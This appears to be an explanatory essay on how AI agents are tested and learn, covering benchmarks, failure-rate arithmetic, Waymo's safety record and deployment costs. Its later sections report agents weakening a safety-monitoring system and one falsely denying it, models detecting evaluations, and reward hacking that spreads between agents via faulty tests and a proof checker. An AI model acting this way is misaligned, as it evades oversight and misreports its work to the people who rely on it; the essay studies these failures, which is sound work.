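An agent may also inherit somebody else's mistakes. *SWE-Residual* (2026) started coding agents from the state in which another agent had left a task. Every agent scored 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when it started clean. The ranking of the agents also changed on one of the two sets of tasks, so a company that chose an agent by its clean-start score could pick the wrong one.

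Graders can miss an agent's mistakes if they look only at the finished product. *ARE-bench* (2026) consists of 75 tasks from researchers' own unfinished projects, including outdated files and failed attempts. Three models each passed about 69% of the tasks when the grading covered only the requested result and general good practice. When the grading also covered earlier decisions and the existing files, they passed between 28.4% and 40.0%.

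But a project's history isn't always the reason an agent fails partway through. In *Take It From Here* (2026), agents took over software projects with the full record of earlier conversations, and on average met every requirement in 4.95% of cases. Giving them a correct list of the current requirements raised the figure only to 8.11%. So the agents often could not make the changes even when they were told what the client wanted.

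*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data analyses and cleared their working environment once partway through. The reset helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt on tasks where it had been doing well. That pattern may be partly due to chance, since an unusually bad or good run tends to be followed by a more typical one. The agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on, possibly because they had less left to do or had stopped checking their earlier work.

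### Three divided by the number of trials

Even a perfect record in a realistic test leaves room for rare failures. Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

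(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 failure-free trials.

Shortcuts that speed up learning don't reduce the number of trials needed. Even if an agent becomes reliable after a few demonstrations, the bound on its failure rate depends only on how many trials it has passed. Copying saves calendar time, because a thousand identical copies can share the 30,000 trials and the result applies to all of them. The trials must be independent, though. If every copy has a fault that shows only on 29 February, testing a thousand copies on 1 March won't reveal it. The evidence also applies only to the system that was tested, so it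 gradually becomes less relevant to an agent that keeps learning.

People get a driving licence after a test of less than an hour. This is reasonable because examiners already know a lot about how people who pass go on to drive. Someone who knew as much about an AI agent could also accept fewer trials, but for a new kind of system that knowledge has to be gathered first.

### 270 million miles

In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

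Waymo's taxis have now driven almost that far. In September 2026, Waymo reported more than 270 million miles without a human driver through the end of June, in an analysis covering Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It estimated that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse.

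Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports a 94% reduction in serious crashes over the first 220 million miles. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports that this amounted to 45 fewer crashes, which implies about 48 for human drivers and about three for Waymo's cars. With so few crashes, luck could have played a part. But the 95% upper bound for a count of three is 7.75, and even at that bound Waymo's average would be about 84% below the human figure, if that figure is right.

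Deaths are harder to judge. Waymo's headline figures combine them with serious injuries, and RAND's requirement of 275 million miles applies only if no deaths occur. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. At the human rate, one would expect only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so a small difference in the count would change the estimate a lot.

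The comparison also depends on the estimate for human drivers. People don't report every minor crash, and Waymo (2023) suggested counting only the kinds people normally report, which came to two in its first million miles. Its safety data use human crash rates on surface streets, so they don't show how the cars would do on a mountain road in snow. Waymo calculates the figures itself. It also changed its vehicles and software as the miles added up, so no single system drove them all. A good average can also hide particular faults. Waymo issued recalls over flooded roads and construction zones during the period these figures cover.

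### How to need fewer miles

Testers can reduce the road miles they need by simulating dangerous moments directly. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. A million miles on the road would include about 100 such cases, enough for a fair estimate of how often they happen. If a driverless car then gets through 3,000 simulated cases without a crash, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000 cases, or one crash per 10 million miles. Showing the same thing on the road would take 30 million miles without such a crash. This method works only if the simulated cases resemble the real ones in whatever makes them dangerous. The tests also cover only the hazards testers thought to include. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes for such tests, which at least ensures that those hazards are real.

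Near misses and minor crashes give evidence sooner because they are much more common than deaths. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over its 270 million miles, compared with about three deaths at the national rate. But using minor events to estimate deaths assumes that such events turn deadly as often for a machine as for a person. A car that brakes faster than any human but doesn't recognise an overturned trailer could have very few minor crashes and still have some terrible ones.

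### A failure of judgement at work

Judgement is even harder to test in advance than driving, because nobody can list the situations that will call for it. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal safety-monitoring system during routine coding tasks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely denied doing so.

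The agents evidently knew that the safeguards might matter, since they had considered the question, but they misjudged how far an instruction about something else extended. OpenAI says the behaviour could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but that it has no satisfying explanation, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI is also testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored and look for reasons to justify doing so. If they do, the false denial would be more worrying than a misread instruction.

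Two cases don't give a failure rate unless we also know how often agents faced the same choice and made it well. But ordinary testing could easily miss a fault like this. If it occurs in one task in 10,000, then 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, while agents that together do 100,000 tasks a day will produce about ten cases in that time.

Once someone has noticed a fault in use, developers can at least test for it. OpenAI has built tests from failures it observed in its long-running models, and found that improving the models' performance on these tests made them behave more safely after release. It also found that models remembered instructions less well on long runs, a weakness that tests made of short tasks would not reveal.

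### Tests that the model recognises

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. In 2025 OpenAI and the safety-testing company Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, and covert actions became about 30 times rarer. But Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* that the models often realised they were being tested. In one test, o3 reasoned that its instructions were probably part of an alignment test, and called them a trap. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they knew they were being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

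Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but a model that has learned to satisfy its grader may behave differently when it detects no sign of grading. Suppose such a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it passes 1,000 tests in a row, only about 100 of them provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the testers would not know which. The upper bound on its failure rate in use is then 3% rather than 0.3%.

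## How does this change the way agents are developed?

Which shortcut a developer should use depends on where experience of the job already exists, how soon the result of an attempt is known, and whether anyone can repeat the attempt. The table compares three jobs.

| | Fixing software faults | Folding laundry | Managing a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing experience | Public code and records of past repairs | Recordings of people's hands and of robots that people steer | Private emails and contracts, general writing on negotiation |
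| Time to feedback | Seconds to hours | Minutes | Hours for a reply, years for loyalty |
| Can attempts be repeated? | Exactly, by thousands of copies at once | Roughly, at a robot's speed | No, because the supplier remembers |
| Left to learn in use | The firm's own code and habits | The household's clothes and cupboards | Nearly everything about this supplier |

Nearly every shortcut works for learning to fix software faults. A model can learn from past repairs in pretraining, practise on broken programs in a sandbox that resets in seconds, and then be used to train a cheaper model. The agent still has to learn local facts, such as that an ugly piece of code must stay because a large client relies on it. A written note is enough to supply these facts, since the agent can already program.

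Text is little help in teaching a robot to fold laundry, because people seldom write down how hard to pull a sleeve. Goldberg's doubts about simulated contact also apply to cloth, which bends everywhere at once. A developer would therefore start with recordings of people folding and then let real robots practise. A robot that folds a shirt every two minutes makes 720 attempts a day, and a fleet of 1,000 makes 720,000. A camera can judge most of the results immediately, and every new robot of the same design can start with the skill the fleet has learned.

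Suppose a purchasing agent presses a parts supplier into a 5% discount. Two years later, during a shortage, the supplier serves its other customers first, and nobody can tell whether the discount was the reason. Another model could play the supplier in thousands of practice negotiations, but the agent would then learn how that model behaves. The newsletter Pathways AI expects that even the large teams of agents it imagines for 2028 may lag at negotiation, because success there can't be checked reliably. A cautious developer would have the agent rely on general knowledge from records, keep readable notes on each supplier, and get a person's approval for any step that is hard to undo.

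### Paying once for experience

Shared experience gets cheaper per customer as the number of customers grows, but local experience doesn't. Suppose that training a model for purchasing work costs $50 million, and that each firm then spends $2,000 teaching its copy about its own suppliers. With *N* firms, the cost per firm is

$50,000,000 / *N* + $2,000

This comes to $502,000 per firm if there are 100 firms, $7,000 if there are 10,000 and $2,050 if there are a million. Agents in a trade with only 100 firms may therefore never get specialised training and have to rely on general skill and notes. Above 25,000 firms, local learning makes up most of the cost, so helping agents learn faster on the job could save more than making training cheaper.

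Practice environments are part of the shared cost, and people still do much of the work to build them. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of the company's tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If that figure rises, giving agents practice could become affordable for smaller trades too.

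Developers of physical machines use simulation together with data from people and working robots. PlusAI (2026), a self-driving truck developer, uses AI agents to control the other vehicles in its simulations, and these agents learn by driving among one another. The company rewards its own driving system for safe, steady progress rather than for beating the other vehicles.

Some developers also want their systems to learn from use. *Era of Experience* (2026) discusses software that helps dispatchers assign jobs to work teams. The software currently trains on experts' ideas of a good assignment. An engineer who works on it would like it to train on what happened after each assignment, and to learn from dispatchers' decisions to override it.

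Investors are backing new companies built around this idea. David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026, it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, founded Core Automation. He considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

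### Whose experience is it?

If 10,000 copies of an agent would each need an hour to learn the same lesson, having one copy learn it and share it with the rest could save 9,999 hours. Pathways AI describes hypothetical agents whose weights change every night and whose developer regularly averages the weights of many copies to combine their lessons. This may not work as well as the newsletter suggests, because averaging did much worse than distillation in the comparison of merging methods that VESSL AI cites.

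Privacy is a harder limit on sharing experience. Pathways AI expects firms to merge what their own agents learn but to refuse to share it with other firms. A purchasing agent's experience includes things other people told it in confidence. If a supplier tells one customer that it is short of cash, it has not agreed to let a rival customer's agent learn from the message, and the first customer can't consent on the supplier's behalf. A developer could share only general lessons, such as the value of confirming delivery dates in writing, but it's hard to be sure that a lesson reveals nothing about its source.

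Withdrawing consent is also easier with notes than with weights. Anyone with access can delete a note, but once training has mixed a lesson into a model's weights, the developer may have to retrain an earlier version without it. If only some users agree to share their experience, the model will learn mostly from the kinds of people who agree. These limits favour large firms, which can pool the experience of thousands of employees without sharing it with anyone outside.

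### An agent that changes after its test

It takes 30,000 trials without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, by the arithmetic in the previous section. If the agent's weights change every night, those trials tested only the previous version. A developer with 1,000 customers, each with its own version, would need to run 30 million trials a night to test every new version to this standard. The developer could instead release changes in batches, repeat a smaller set of tests on each batch, and keep the last tested version to fall back on. Keeping the weights fixed and letting the agent learn only by writing notes makes changes easier to inspect, but a bad note can also change the agent's behaviour.

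Copies of an agent add another difficulty because they tend to make the same mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they are copies that miss the same faults. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that bad behaviour picked up from the current input may also appear in many copies at once, and that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each is safe alone.

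Agents can learn bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to use tricks to pass tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected wrong answer. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model tested, cheated.

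| What the agent saw | Cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record of teammates' work with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The teammate does not account for all of the jump from 7% to 94%, because agents in teams also saw the sentence about acceptance. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, the first one raised cheating from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate went up from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

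An accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that using it is allowed. This apparent permission matters, because agents copied the same code at different rates when only its label changed. But agents also copied rejected cheats, perhaps because every honest solution failed the test and the cheat showed how to pass it.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had started with an empty record. The models' weights never changed, so clearing the input removed most of the increase. An agent that trained on its own day's work might keep the habit, but Vaid leaves that question open. Training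 can spread odd behavior. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) mentions a feedback loop that left several models fixated on creatures.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the code of six neighbours. With one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Warnings worked best before the cheat gained approval. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was labelled "accepted". On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

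All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments started with a planted cheat. But cheating also spread without being planted in a Google DeepMind study described by tbreak, a technology site. In that study, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the proof checker, and fake proofs spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and complained. Vaid advises labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would also keep some cheats out of the experience that later agents learn from.

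### Does the world set a speed limit?

If agents have to learn from use, progress may depend on how quickly people adopt them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this part of their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because new methods have to become products, people have to adopt the products, and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage takes time, and developers need lessons from the later stages to improve the earlier ones.

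Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this by comparing AlphaZero's few hours of self-play with the many years of field trials behind Waymo's cars. Another example is a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor add that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and that societies probably won't and shouldn't let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

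In their newest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they see a growing gap between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They think the main limit on AI's effects will be the speed of human and organisational change. An agent that learned purchasing in a week would therefore not refute them, since firms might still take years to reorganise around it.

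Simulation and copying weaken the argument about learning more than the argument about adoption. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues produced natural-looking driving entirely through self-play, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. That is nearly four times the distance Waymo had reported driving without a human driver by June 2026. A car that has practised in simulation has less to learn on real roads, though Waymo's recalls show that it still needs practice there. A software update can then pass what one car learns to the rest.

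AI-run research could loosen the limit further, since much AI research takes place on computers and doesn't have to wait for customers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November figures show agents working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Researchers said that the main ideas behind its newest models still came mostly from people. One thought people were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was far from sure that this would last.

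How much faster research makes overall progress depends on what it can't speed up. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up as

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Suppose half of a project is computer work and half is waiting to see how customers use a product. Making the computer work 100 times faster makes the whole project only 1.98 times faster. If 95% is computer work, the project becomes about 17 times faster. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, uses this relationship, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that a few persistent bottlenecks could prevent explosive progress.

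R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test of whether agents can do the less routine part of research. In each of two runs, an agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the central question of an unpublished paper. The papers' human authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments but gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and neither spent half of its $3,000 budget for using the model. Two runs are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and the main model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer the newest.

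Research that produced a better learner would be the biggest threat to the speed limit. An agent that needed a tenth as many trials would save time even on jobs with slow feedback, where faster programming can't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could discover an improvement of this general kind. It compared their attempts with a human-made method that trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen this method, and their best attempts achieved at most 15% of its gain.
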